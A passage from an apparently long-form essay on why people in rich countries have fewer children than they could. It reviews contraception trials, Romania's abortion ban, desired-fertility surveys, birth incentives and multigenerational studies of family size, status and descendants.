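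| Abortion | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Births if nothing held them down | 15.8 | 14.1 |
| Product of the five | 6.0 | 2.2 |

If women in Burkina Faso had used contraception as much as Colombian women did, and nothing else had changed, their fertility would have been 0.83 × 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.95 × 15.8, or about 2.7 children per woman instead of 6.0. That change alone would close most of the gap in fertility between the two countries. Breastfeeding and abstinence after birth lowered fertility more in Burkina Faso, where they accounted for about eighteen infertile months per birth, than in Colombia, where they accounted for about nine.

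Bongaarts calculates the last factor by dividing a country's actual fertility by the four indices, so the equation always balances for any single country. Using the same average value, 15.4, for all 36 countries in the study is more of a test. The predictions then miss by about 0.6 of a birth, which is fairly good given that the abortion figures are mostly regional guesses.

None of this tells us why Colombians use contraception. If they had wanted six children, they could have left the pills in the pharmacy.

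### Small families before the pill

French couples began having fewer children in the late eighteenth century, roughly a hundred years before most of Europe and decades before cheap rubber condoms existed. They relied mainly on withdrawal, along with abstinence and some abortion.

The Princeton European Fertility Project, started by the demographer Ansley Coale in 1963, traced the later fertility decline through several hundred European provinces. It measured fertility within marriage separately from the proportion of women who married, to avoid mistaking late marriage for family limitation. In most provinces outside France, fertility within marriage began its lasting fall between about 1890 and 1920. The provinces differed widely in wealth, schooling and infant mortality when the fall began, and neighbouring provinces with a common language tended to change together. Guner (2026), in *Demographic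 Transitions Past and Present*, likewise connects the spread of small families with communication and social learning rather than with any one level of development.

*The Downside of Fertility* (Goldin 2025) reports that white women in the United States averaged 4.55 children around 1870 and 2.12 in 1935. Better child survival explains only part of this fall, because the number of children who lived to age five also fell, from 3.41 to about 2.0 per woman. American women could not get the pill until a quarter of a century later. Goldin concludes that contraception and legal abortion are "never sufficient and not always necessary" for a fall in births.

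A weaker argument compares whole populations. Around 1800, northern and western Europe had about 31 births a year per 1,000 people, while the poorest countries in 1990, leaving out China and India, had 38. But Europeans married late, which lowers the birth rate even if no married couple is trying to limit how many children it has.

Withdrawal fits the sweetener comparison poorly because it takes self-control when desire is strongest and gives up some of the pleasure. A couple who practised it for fifteen years accepted a worse sex life because they did not want another baby. Such couples already had that aim before the pill made it much easier to achieve.

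### Giving people contraceptives

The best-known test of access to contraception took place in Matlab, a poor rural district of Bangladesh. In 1977, health workers began regularly visiting married women at home in about half of its villages and offering them a choice of contraceptives, and later also vaccinations and other care. The whole Matlab area had 180,000 people in 149 villages, including those not visited, according to PRB's *Family Planning and Family Well-Being*. *Comprehensive review of the evidence regarding the effectiveness of community-based primary health care* reports that by 1984, 46% of women in the programme villages used contraception, compared with 16% in the comparison villages.

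Joshi and Schultz (2013), in *Family Planning and Women's and Children's Health*, estimate that the programme also lowered fertility by about 17%, and that the difference lasted nearly two decades. But the gap had nearly closed by 2005. According to *Causes of Maternal Mortality Decline in Matlab, Bangladesh*, the total fertility rate had fallen since 1979 from 4.9 to 2.7 in the programme area and from 6.9 to 2.8 in the comparison area. The government had extended similar services to the comparison area by 1989, which must account for some of the decline there. Lam (2021), in *Reduced fertility from better access to contraception may not improve women's health*, also points to falling child mortality, the growth of cities and women's education.

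An earlier experiment in the same district had a different result. In 1975 workers delivered free pills and condoms to people's doors, and in the second year fertility was 1.8% higher in the villages that received them. So the later programme's visits, advice and wider choice of methods probably mattered more than the price. It is hard to tell whether they changed what women wanted or only removed worries and obstacles, because the programme supplied them all together.

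*The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in rural Burkina Faso that isolated the effect of price on fertility. The trial enrolled 14,545 households from 499 villages around 100 health centres. At half of the centres, chosen at random, women received vouchers for free contraception for three years, while women at the other half received vouchers for 10% off. An implant cost about five dollars to insert, which is a lot where half the rural population lives on $250 a year or less.

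In the group with the small discount, 62% of women had a baby during the three years. The share was 1.7 percentage points lower with free contraception, a difference that could easily be chance, and the data rule out a fall of more than about four points. The vouchers mostly paid for contraception that women would have used anyway, and did not bring in new users.

Dupas and colleagues also investigated why the vouchers might have failed. Villagers believed that about 20% of young children died, when the true figure was nearer 10%, so the researchers gave some households the correct figure. In other villages they staged public debates or showed a film about family size. Neither approach had a detectable effect on births, although the mortality information was a poor test because it did not change people's beliefs. Free contraception did not significantly reduce births even among women who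 had said they could not afford it.

The simplest explanation is that most of these couples wanted large families. Women wanted six children on average and men nine, and 92% of the women wanted at least one more. Three years is a short time, and births fell slightly more among women who lived close to a health centre, though the fall was still not significant. But if births had been high only because people wanted sex, cheap contraception should have reduced them much more.

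### Taking contraceptives away

In October 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's dictator, banned most abortions without warning and cut off the supply of modern contraceptives. Romanians had depended on abortion, with four for every live birth in 1965. According to *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education and Fertility* (Pop-Eleches 2009), the total fertility rate jumped from 1.9 to 3.7 within a year, then fell over three or four years to a level still above that of neighbouring countries. When the government fell in December 1989 and the ban ended, births dropped by 30% almost at once. This drop was probably not just a reaction to the collapse of communism, judging by a comparison with Moldova, which has a largely Romanian population and had no such ban.

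Romania is the best evidence for the familiar story, because it shows that access can matter a great deal where people already rely on it. Women who spent most of their fertile years under the ban had about half a child more on average than they would have had without it, an increase of 25%. But that increase is far smaller than would be expected from the yearly figures for 1967, and it brought the average to roughly two and a half children per woman, far below the Hutterites' eleven.

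University graduates kept their families very small even under the ban, one of the harshest policies in modern Europe. In 1988 and 1989, while it was still in force, the total fertility rate was 1.4 for graduates, 1.9 for women with secondary education and 3.2 for those with only primary education. After the ban ended, the rates fell to 1.0, 1.4 and 2.1.

Illegal abortions became common in Romania despite the great risk to women. By the late 1980s, Romanian women were dying from pregnancy-related causes at ten times the rate of women in any other European country. People who accept such a risk to avoid a birth strongly wish not to have another child at that time.

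### Does desired family size explain the differences between countries?

Pritchett (1994), in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies*, makes the general case that people have many children where they want many. Pritchett, an economist then at the World Bank, compared actual fertility in developing countries with the fertility they would have had if no woman had exceeded the family size she said she wanted. The line that best fits the data is

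actual fertility = 1.36 + 0.89 × desired fertility

and it accounts for about 90% of the variation between countries. Where desired fertility is five, the line predicts 5.8 children, and where it is two, it predicts 3.1. Women everywhere have roughly one more child than they want, and the large differences are in what they want.

Mothers may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they never wanted a child they already have, so Pritchett checked the result using a question about whether women with two, four or six children wanted any more. The result barely changed. He also thinks it unsurprising that the price of contraception matters so little, since contraception costs about 1% of what a child costs. Motor oil makes up about the same share of the cost of running a car, and few people would buy a car because oil had become free.

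Critics accept that the number of children people want matters, but think Pritchett underrates access to contraception. Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agree that social and economic conditions are very important causes of falling fertility, but reject the conclusion that family planning programmes do little. The most detailed reply is Casterline (2009), *Demographic Transition and Unwanted Fertility*. Using 238 surveys, far more than Pritchett had, Casterline reproduced the original result almost exactly. But the usual measure of desired fertility is calculated by subtracting unwanted births from actual births, so desired and actual fertility are bound to move together. A measure based on whether women want another child explains 83% of the variation in fertility instead of 91%.

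Casterline's second objection is that the usual measure of unwanted fertility divides unwanted births by all women, although only women who want no more children can have one. If 20 of 100 women want no more children and 30% of those 20 have a baby anyway within some period, there are six unwanted births. If 60 of the 100 later want no more, but only 10% of them have a baby, there are again six. The measure therefore stays the same, even though women who want to stop are now a third as likely to have a baby.

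Casterline counted only the women at risk and found that, in 44 countries since the 1970s, falls in unwanted fertility contributed at least as much to fertility decline as falls in wanted fertility. Surprisingly, growth in the proportion of women who wanted to stop having children contributed very little. This seriously weakens Pritchett's claim that access to contraception hardly matters. The familiar story is partly true, since many women did have children because they had sex and had no good way to prevent pregnancy.

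The dispute matters more for aid budgets than for the question of what people want. Pritchett argues that couples came to want fewer children and found ways to have fewer, while Casterline argues that many already wanted to stop and became better able to do so. On either account, contraception mostly prevented births that the women did not want, at least at the time.

### What people say they want

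Surveys ask about family size in several ways. An ideal is the number of children someone thinks best, often for families in general. An intention is the number someone plans to have, given their partner, age and income, and it is usually lower.

In *Two Is Best?*, Sobotka and Beaujouan (2014) compiled European surveys going back to 1979 and found that a two-child ideal had become nearly universal among women. Americans name somewhat higher numbers. When Gallup asked them in 2023 about the ideal number of children for a family, the average answer was about 2.7.

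People tend to have fewer children than they plan to, as well as fewer than they consider ideal. Beaujouan and Berghammer (2019), in *The Gap Between Lifetime Fertility Intentions and Completed Fertility in Europe and the United States*, compared the number of children that women born in the early 1970s said in their early twenties they intended to have with the number that women of the same generation had by about 40. In all twenty countries, women had fewer children on average than they had intended, and more were childless than had planned to be. Some presumably changed their minds, so not all of the gap represents children they still wanted.

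Other people don't want children at all. In the Pew survey of October 2021, 44% of childless Americans under 50 thought they were unlikely ever to have a child, and 56% of that group said they simply did not want one. The rest gave reasons such as health, money or the lack of a partner. But Geruso and Spears find that childlessness explains only 38% of the fall in completed fertility in the rich countries they studied, and that in many populations even the women who become mothers average too few children for replacement.

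The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) and the polling company YouGov ran the largest recent survey on whether people expect to have the number of children they want. They surveyed about 14,000 people in 14 countries, which range from South Korea to Nigeria and contain 37% of the world's population. One person in five expected not to have the number they wanted (UNFPA, 2025). Most of these people expected to have too few, according to UNFPA's *Fertility fallacy*. Money was the most common main reason for having fewer children than desired, and 39% named it (UN News, 2025). Insecure work and fear of the future, including climate change and war, came next.

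GMA Network reports that 32% of women in the survey had experienced an unintended pregnancy, and 23% had wanted a child at a time when they could not have one.

People who say that money is the obstacle to having the children they want may be right, but that is also an easy answer to give an interviewer. Government payments to parents provide a better test of whether they are right.

### How much do births respond to money and childcare?

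From 2007 to 2010 Spain paid €2,500 for each new baby. González and Trommlerová (2023), in *Cash transfers and fertility*, estimate that births rose by 3% when the payment began and fell by 6% after it ended. Spanish women averaged about 1.4 children at the time, so a 3% rise is about 0.04 of a child per woman. The payment was small compared with the cost of raising a child, so one would expect a small response even from parents who badly wanted another.

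Quebec paid more in the 1990s, up to C$8,000 for a third or later child. Milligan (2005) found in *Subsidizing the Stork* that births rose by about 25% among families who could get the full amount. That is a large effect, but it applies to the minority of couples who already had two children and were considering a third.

Childcare may raise fertility more than cash does. *Child-Care Availability and Fertility in Norway* (Rindfuss et al., 2010) estimated that going from no nursery places to places for 60% of young children led the average woman to have between 0.5 and 0.7 more children. If so, many Norwegians had wanted another child and were waiting for practical help. Norway has since provided places for nearly all young children, but its yearly fertility rate still fell to about 1.4 children per woman by 2023.

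Short-run results also tend to overstate the effect of these policies, because a bonus can lead couples to have children they had already planned, only earlier. Geruso and Spears conclude that policies to encourage births can change yearly birth numbers a lot without substantially changing how many children women have in their lives. Goldin thinks the main obstacle is that educated women cannot be sure the father will do his share at home, and she doubts that existing policies address it.

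Our couple, with their spare bedroom and two children, might have a third if they had a nursery place or if the husband helped more. Couples like them are a reason not to treat every missing birth as a choice. But if American women had the 2.7 children that Gallup's respondents considered ideal, instead of about 1.6, they would still have fewer than half as many as Amish women. Unmet wishes can account for about one of the four or more children that separate the two groups, and most Americans do not say they want the rest.

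## Do smaller families leave more descendants in the long run?

The strongest argument that low fertility is adaptive is that a third child might leave parents with fewer grandchildren than stopping at two would. Parents who stop at two could then be maximizing their fitness, whether or not they know it. This argument depends on the quantity–quality trade-off between having more children and investing more in each.

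If a couple has n children, and each of those children goes on to have g(n) children on average, the couple's number of grandchildren is

G = n × g(n)

A couple with two children will have more grandchildren than a couple with four only if the two children have, on average, more than twice as many children each as the four do. If children from four-child families have 1.5 children each, children from two-child families must have more than three each.

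The same condition applies to spending. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) treats the number of children as the parents' total resources divided by the amount they invest in each child. Doubling the investment per child halves the number of children, so it produces more grandchildren only if each child then has more than twice as many children.

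### Lack's clutches

The ornithologist David Lack worked out this argument for birds in the 1940s. Until then, biologists had explained large clutches as a way for a species to keep up its numbers where many birds died. Lack replied that selection acts on individuals. A bird that raises fewer chicks than it could will leave fewer descendants than its neighbours, whatever the species needs, and one that lays too many eggs will see its chicks starve. Clutch size should therefore settle at the largest brood the parents can usually feed.

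Researchers have tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests, so that some parents have more chicks to feed and others fewer. If Lack was right, the untouched nests should produce the most surviving young. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, report that untouched nests did best in some experiments, enlarged broods in others, and reduced broods in a few.

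The results are mixed partly because counting the young that survive one season misses later effects on both parents and offspring. Kestrels with enlarged broods raised more young that year but were less likely to live to breed again. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) describes a parasitic wasp in which crowding hardly affected the survival of the young but made them smaller and less fertile as adults. A fair test in humans therefore has to follow the children until they have finished having children themselves.

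### Large families before modern birth control

In populations with high fertility and high mortality, children in large families often die at higher rates. But Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder know of only one study in which the parents with the most births ended up with fewer surviving children than parents with somewhat smaller families. The extra deaths may rarely outweigh the extra births because children in farming villages start working early, relatives help to raise them, and many die of infections that better parenting would not have prevented.

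Surviving siblings may still compete for what they need to marry. Among herders in East Africa, where marriage depends on family wealth, men with more brothers had fewer children, but women with more sisters did not. In rural Ethiopia, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children if the family handed down its land, but siblings made little difference where the government had redistributed it. This comparison is fairly close to an experiment, and it suggests that dividing the inheritance caused the harm. Even so, parents in such societies have mostly responded by favouring one heir, and have kept having several children in case some died.

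Church records from Finland show how much the drawbacks of a large family depended on resources. Gillespie and colleagues followed 437 mothers born between 1709 and 1815, along with their 2,888 children and 6,470 grandchildren. Landless women averaged 5.9 births and 12 grandchildren, while women in landowning families averaged 7.5 births and 18 grandchildren.

For both landowners and the landless, the share of children who survived and became parents fell by about three percentage points with each additional birth. Among landowners, parents who came from larger families had more children themselves, which made up for the loss. Among the landless, parents from larger families had no more children than anyone else, so the number of grandchildren per birth fell by about 0.12 with each additional birth.

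Landless families therefore faced a real but mild trade-off. By a rough calculation from the fitted line, a landless mother of two had about 2.5 grandchildren per birth, or five in total, while a mother of four had about 2.2 per birth, or nine in total. The total keeps rising until about eleven births. Each further birth began to add noticeably fewer grandchildren only at about seven births, close to the average for the whole sample.

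A similar pattern appears in a much larger sample from Iceland. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* (Lynch, 2016) used a national genealogy to study 167,280 people born between 1700 and 1919. Each additional sibling was associated with about 0.07 fewer children and a lifespan nine months shorter. People with one sibling had 2.55 children on average, and people with three siblings had 2.50, so parents of two could expect about 5.1 grandchildren and parents of four about 10. People with more than ten siblings lived to about 44 on average, compared with 52 for those with one, but they still had about two children each.

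### Four generations in Uppsala

The couple with the spare bedroom live in very different conditions, where nearly all children survive and education is expensive. The best evidence from a rich country is *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012). The study covered 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to the end of 2009. Cohort members came from families with an average of 3.2 children but had an average of only 1.7 themselves.

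Goodman and colleagues measured social success by school marks, university entry and family income, and reproductive success by survival to age 16, marriage before 40 and number of children. They compared people by how many children the cohort members' parents had, adjusting for the parents' social class, the mother's age and marital status, and the cohort member's weight and maturity at birth.

Cohort members from families of one or two children had clear social advantages over those from families of seven or more. Their school marks were 0.33 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely people in a group differ), and their family incomes were 0.21 higher. The gap in university entry was equivalent to 0.96 standard deviations. The gaps between children of the highest social class and children of unskilled manual workers were larger, at 0.41 for school marks, 0.77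 for income and 1.41 for university entry. Growing up in a small family helped most in families that already had a high social position.

The table gives the unadjusted figures for later generations.

| | Parents of cohort member had 1–2 children | Parents had 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort members who entered university | 14.8% | 4.0% |
| Their children who entered university | 37.0% | 27.9% |
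| Their grandchildren who entered university | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Children per cohort member | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Children per child of a cohort member | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Children per grandchild, by 2009 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Children from families of two and families of seven had the same number of children on average. For parents of two to have more grandchildren than parents of seven, their children would have needed more than 3.5 times as many children each. Multiplying the averages gives parents of two about 3.3 grandchildren and 5.9 great-grandchildren, and parents of seven about 11.6 grandchildren and 21.5 great-grandchildren.

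Some of the adjusted gap in the last row may close with time, because many of the grandchildren were still young in 2009. About three-quarters of the gap comes from descendants of large families having children earlier, and descendants of smaller families may catch up.

Goodman and colleagues also examined how many children the cohort members themselves had, and estimated what each person's living descendants would add in future. The estimate is

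E = Σ r × v, summed over all living descendants,

where r is the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member and v is the number of further births the descendant could expect at the rates of 2009, given their age, sex and existing children. A childless woman of 39, for example, had about a 7% chance of giving birth within a year, and her value of v adds up such chances over the rest of her fertile life.

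Estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children a cohort member had, in both higher- and lower-class families, and did not level off even among the largest families. The correlation was 0.84, though this is slightly inflated because more than a quarter of the cohort had no children and therefore scored zero on both measures. If there were an ideal family size, estimated fitness should have peaked there, so the nearly straight line is hard to reconcile with an ideal of two children.

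### Why social success did not bring more descendants

By the time the cohort's children were born, money and education could do very little more to keep children alive. Among these children, 99.4% survived to 16 whether the cohort member had grown up in a small or a large family, and about 81% married before 40 in both groups. A farm could bring a family more grandchildren in eighteenth-century Finland. In twentieth-century Sweden, a degree led to a better job, and the graduate's children were more likely to get degrees too, but having a degree did not lead to more children.

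Men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, showed the same pattern over a shorter period. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues studied them between 1990 and 1993 and found that men with fewer children had sons and daughters with more education and higher incomes. But these sons and daughters did not have more children to make up for their smaller number. Goodman and colleagues criticize the sample as opportunistic and limited to men, though its results agree with theirs. Similar research on American military personnel and German physicians also agrees.

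The Albuquerque result is striking because Kaplan's own theory gives natural selection a large role in family size. Kaplan and colleagues argue that selection equipped foragers to adjust their number of children to what each child needed. They expected this adjustment to maximize fitness under foraging conditions, but they do not think it does today, when parents' concern for their children's skills and status can lead them to have very few children.

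The Swedish and American results are good evidence for the behaviour claim because they count later descendants as well as children. They are weaker evidence for the goal claim because some parents may stop at two children, mistakenly believing that this will give them more grandchildren.

### Could the benefit come later?

Perhaps small families do leave more descendants, but only after more generations than anyone has yet followed. Goodman and colleagues set out to test several theoretical models in which parents who invest heavily in a few children have fewer descendants at first but more in the end.

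Smaller families can leave more descendants in the long run only if wealth or status passes strongly from parents to children and at some point leads to more surviving descendants. The rich descendants must also stop limiting their family size to preserve wealth. A lineage that has two children per family in every generation, so that each can inherit a fortune, may stay rich indefinitely but never have as many descendants as a lineage that has four.

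The advantage a smaller family needs can be small if it lasts. A family with two children starts with half as many as a family with four, so to catch up after k further generations, its descendants must average 2^(1/k) times as many children each as the larger family's descendants. That is 41% more over two generations, 15% more over five, and only 7% more over ten, a difference too small for many studies to detect.

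In Uppsala, though, the children of cohort members from the smallest families had about 4% fewer children than the children of those from the largest. The social advantage that might have produced extra descendants also faded. The gap in university entry shrank from 0.96 standard deviations among cohort members to 0.37 among their children and 0.20 among their grandchildren. The gap in income was close to zero by then, so any benefit in the tenth generation would have to come from an advantage that had largely disappeared by the third.

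Rare disasters could make wealth more valuable than it looks in ordinary times. Boone and Kessler proposed in 1999 that high-status families might gain in the long run by surviving crises that wipe out poorer ones. The principle is sound, because long-run growth depends heavily on avoiding very bad years. Suppose a catastrophe strikes every third generation. If rich families have two children and poor families have four, the poor lineage will be eight times as large by then. To come out ahead, the rich must be more than eight times as likely to survive. If the averages are 2 and 2.4 instead, the rich need to be only about 1.7 times as likely to survive, which is much more plausible.

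The Uppsala records can't rule this out, because Sweden had no famine or war on its own soil between 1915 and 2009. The Finnish records are more useful because crop failures and epidemics were common in the period that Gillespie and colleagues studied. Landowning families did leave more grandchildren than the landless, but they also had more births, so they were not gaining security by having smaller families.

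Parents might also limit their families to protect their children from downward mobility. This could maximize fitness if people who fell below a certain level of wealth rarely had children. Herders may face such a threshold if a man cannot marry without livestock.

The Swedish figures offer this defence a little support. Cohort members whose parents belonged to the highest class had 1.85 children on average, compared with 1.62 for the children of unskilled manual workers, and the advantage of high birth was greater for people from small families. But the difference is far too small for smaller families to produce more grandchildren. If a high-class couple had four children instead of two, and all four had only as many children as people born into the lowest class, the couple would still have about 6.5 grandchildren (4 × 1.62) instead of 3.7 (2 × 1.85). This is only a rough guide, because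 it compares people born into different classes rather than people who fell from one to the other. But for the two-child couple to have more grandchildren, falling in class would have to more than halve the number of children each person had.

### How far to trust the records

Researchers can't move children between families at random, as they do with chicks. Wealthier or healthier parents may be able to have more children and also give each of them more, which would hide the disadvantage of growing up in a large family. Goodman and colleagues adjusted for social class, but parents within a class still differ in income and health. Those differences could easily hide a disadvantage of a few per cent. To overturn the result for families of two and four children, they would have to hide one large enough to halve the number of children each person later had.

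Child deaths can create the opposite error. Parents who lose a baby may have another to replace it, so large families can have high death rates even if family size didn't cause the deaths. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the Finnish data. It matters much less for the later Swedish generations, in which very few children died.

Inherited fertility is harder to deal with. People from large families may want large families themselves, because of their genes or their upbringing, and this could cancel out the harm from sharing their parents' resources. That doesn't matter if the question is which kinds of people leave the most descendants, but it does for our couple, whose genes will be the same whether or not they have a third child. If sharing harmed their existing children and no inherited tendency offset that harm, the couple would gain fewer grandchildren from a third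 child than the averages suggest.

In Lynch's Icelandic data, the correlation between the number of children parents had and the number their children had was about zero, while the correlation between full siblings was 0.19. That suggests that a shared upbringing matters more than shared genes, although a disadvantage of coming from a large family could itself have lowered the correlation between parents and children.

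Sample loss is a minor problem in the Swedish study. Goodman and colleagues traced 98% of the original births and excluded only 139 people for emigrating. Their data on the size of the families cohort members grew up in are less complete. For 47% of the sample, they had to rely on the mother's hospital records, which miss children she had later or elsewhere. Some large families were therefore probably counted as small, which would blur the contrast between the two, but the main results were the same when the researchers used only the people with the best records.

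The cohort also comes from one part of one country with a generous welfare state. Large families might disadvantage children more where parents must pay for school and medical care. The fitness estimate counts only direct descendants, so it leaves out help to relatives, though in rich countries such help rarely makes up for having fewer children.

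## Wealth, status and number of children

If couples stop at two because a third child costs too much, richer people should have more children than poorer ones. Someone whose goal was fitness would use a pay rise to raise another child. Spending the money on existing children instead would serve that goal only if it led to more descendants later, which it did not do in the Uppsala study.

Comparing rich and poor people should help show how much of the shortfall comes from a lack of money. The findings differ by century, by the sex of the people studied and by how researchers measured income. For much of the twentieth century, more successful people seemed to have fewer children.

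### Before industrialization

In societies without modern industry, men of higher status tend to have more children. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) pooled 288 statistical associations from 46 studies. The studies measured status by physical strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and reproductive success by wives, births or surviving children. The average correlation was 0.19, so status accounted for less than 4% of the variation in men's reproductive success.

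Among other primates, the correlation between a male's rank and his mating success was 0.80. The correlation between status and reproductive success was much weaker in humans, for whom status was an advantage but did not determine who reproduced. The two results are not fully comparable, because the human studies also measured outcomes other than mating success.

The correlation hardly depended on how people got their food. It was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who grew crops in garden plots and 0.18 for those who farmed with ploughs. It was higher for herders, at 0.29, but that figure comes from only 15 results. Status did more to increase the number of births than to keep children alive. The studies cover only men, so we can't tell from them whether high-status women also had more children.

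English wills usually named a man's living children and gave some idea of what he owned. Clark and Hamilton (2006), in *Survival of the Richest*, used wills from 1585 to 1638 and found that the richest men left twice as many children as the poorest. Since the economy was not growing, there were not enough high positions for all these children, and most of those who changed social position moved down.

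In England, this advantage disappeared among men who married after about 1780. Clark and Cummins, in *Malthus to Modernity*, studied 14,865 wills of men who died between 1500 and 1914. Rich men who married before about 1780 had more than four surviving children on average, while those who married later had three or fewer, about the same as everyone else. Poorer men's families grew meanwhile, which hid the change in the national averages. Fertility within marriage did not fall in England as a whole until about 1890, so the rich began having smaller families a century before most people, and long before modern contraceptives.

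Wills are imperfect evidence, because richer men were more likely to leave one and because Clark and Cummins had complete information about property for only 26% of their sample. As a check, they traced 47 men who died in 1862 leaving wills that went through the courts, and 48 who died that year without such wills. Both groups averaged about two children. This suggests little bias in 1862, but rich and poor had similar numbers of children by then, so the check is weak evidence about possible bias in 1600.

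A more serious objection is that some members of the elite never married or had no children. de la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf, in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, took these people into account and found that the middle class left the most descendants, while the elite did no better than the lower class. Clark and Cummins also cite an older finding that England's ducal families generally had fewer surviving children than average between 1350 and 1729. Wealth probably increased the number of surviving children over most of the range, but its effect at the very top is doubtful.

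### Vining's problem

Sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by natural selection, had assumed that people use favourable circumstances to increase their share of the next generation's genes. Daniel Vining argued in *Social versus reproductive success* (1986) that people in modern cities do the opposite. Those with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children.

Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, summarizes some of Vining's data. In England and Wales, couples of higher social class had fewer surviving children. In Japan and the United States, prominent and wealthy men listed in *Who's Who* or the Forbes 400 had no more children than average for people born in the same years.

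Vining found one exception to the usual inverse relation between success and number of children. Among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising, the more successful had more children. Vining pointed out that sociobiologists most often cited this group to support their assumption, although the inverse relation held both before and after it.

The exception may explain why, in the Uppsala study, cohort members born into the highest class had slightly more children than those born into the lowest. They were in their twenties and thirties during roughly those years, and the difference might have gone the other way if they had been born thirty years earlier or later. The exception also makes it hard to argue that success always reduces fertility. But a person who wanted descendants would have used wealth to have more of them in any decade, not only during a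 baby boom.

Later research suggests that the inverse relation was less consistent than Vining's summary implies. In *Social class and net fertility before, during, and after the demographic transition*, Dribe and Scalone (2014) used Swedish censuses to count young children per woman in each class. In the late nineteenth century, the upper and middle classes had the fewest children, and less skilled workers had the most. By the 1960s, the middle class had the fewest, and farmers and rural labourers had the most. In both periods, the classes with the most children had about 40% more than those with the fewest, but where people lived accounted for about half of the class differences.

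The economist Gary Becker suggested in 1960 that the inverse relation between wealth and number of children arose because poorer Americans knew less about contraception. This may well explain why the poor had so many children, but it does not explain why the rich, who could afford more, wanted so few.

Others replied that evolutionary theory should predict proxy motives, such as sexual desire, rather than numbers of births. Vining's argument still largely holds. If people pursue sex and status but no longer have more children as a result, the assumption that they use favourable circumstances to increase their genetic representation is still false.

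A critic might also say that rich families today are not failing, since nearly all their children survive. The title of one of Vining's replies to commentators, *Relative fitness is enough* (1987), suggests an answer: rich couples with two surviving children still have lower relative fitness if poor couples have three.

Vining proposed that sociobiologists might do better to measure how fast and in what direction selection is changing modern populations. Such measurements don't depend on people maximizing anything.

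### Conceptions without contraception

In 1993 the anthropologist Daniel Pérusse tested whether high-status men would have had more children if contraception did not exist. Pérusse, in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, asked men in Quebec about their sex lives as well as their children, and estimated how many conceptions each man would have caused. Kanazawa gives the formula as

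NPC = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^Pᵢ], summed over all of a man's partners,

where NPC is the number of potential conceptions in some period, p is the chance that one act of intercourse leads to conception, and Pᵢ is the number of times he had sex with partner i. The term (1 − p)^Pᵢ is the chance that she would not have conceived at all, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that she would.

Under the formula, having more partners raises a man's score much more than having sex more often with the same partner. If p is 3%, a man who has sex 100 times with one woman scores 0.95, while a man who has sex ten times with each of ten women scores 2.6, because a woman who is already pregnant cannot conceive again.

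After controlling for age, Pérusse found no correlation between men's status and their number of children. Status did correlate with potential conceptions, at 0.16 in the whole sample and 0.63 among unmarried men in their thirties. Pérusse concluded that status still gave men more opportunities to reproduce, but that contraception and monogamy kept these from producing children. The abstract attributes "as much as 62%" of the variation in potential fertility to status, but that is the figure at best, and the whole-sample correlation of 0.16 corresponds to less than 3%.

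Pérusse's sample was 433 French-speaking white men whom the researchers reached through acquaintances of students at two universities. Pérusse called it representative, but Kanazawa and several earlier critics disagreed. Some subgroups had only 8 or 14 men. Pérusse also relied on simple correlations within groups, which could reflect some other difference between high- and low-status men.

Kanazawa repeated the test with the General Social Survey, a large national survey of American adults. Men with higher incomes reported more partners and more frequent sex, even after he adjusted for age, race, religion and marital status. Among unmarried women, income made no difference to the number of partners. The effect for men was small, since income and the other factors together explained only 4% of the variation in their lifetime number of partners.

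The estimate also assumes that people would behave the same way without contraception, a problem that better samples do not solve. Many women would presumably refuse casual partners if they risked pregnancy each time. The formula also counts each man separately, so if a woman sleeps with three men in a month, it can count a pregnancy for all three when only one of them could cause it. Both problems exaggerate the advantage of men with many partners. It is still plausible that successful men have more sex but do not use their success to have more children.

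### Lifetime incomes in Sweden

Swedish tax records have since considerably changed our understanding of how income relates to childbearing. Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, added up the yearly incomes of everyone born in Sweden between 1940 and 1970, except people who had emigrated or died young. The records ran from 1968 to 2012 and covered ages 20 to 60 as far as possible.

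Richer men had more children in every cohort. Men in the lowest income groups averaged fewer than 1.5 children by age 50, while those in the higher groups averaged well over two. Men with the highest incomes averaged close to 3.5 children if they were born in 1940 and close to 2.5 if they were born in 1950 or 1960, though these groups were small.

Women with very low incomes had the most children among women born in 1940, but the fewest among those born in 1960. In the 1960 group, the average number of children was highest among women who had received about 5 to 6 million kronor by age 50, somewhat above the typical amount. The average was slightly lower at higher incomes, but even women with very high incomes had more children than average.

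Part of this reversal depends on what counts as income. Kolk's main measure is income after tax, including child allowances and parental leave payments. The state normally pays the allowance to the mother, so having children directly raises her income on this measure. When Kolk looked only at earnings from work, the positive relation for later-born women was much weaker, and those with five children earned the least. Even so, women born in 1970 who had two children by age 42 had earned more than childless women, despite spending over two years on average away from work. For men, the relation was about equally strong on both measures, so child benefits cannot explain it.

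Kolk examined whether richer people have more children, and in recent generations in Sweden they clearly do. This does not prove that money causes people to have children. Fathers may work longer hours because they have a family to support, and employers may favour them. Poor health can also reduce both a man's income and his chance of finding a partner.

### Why the studies disagree

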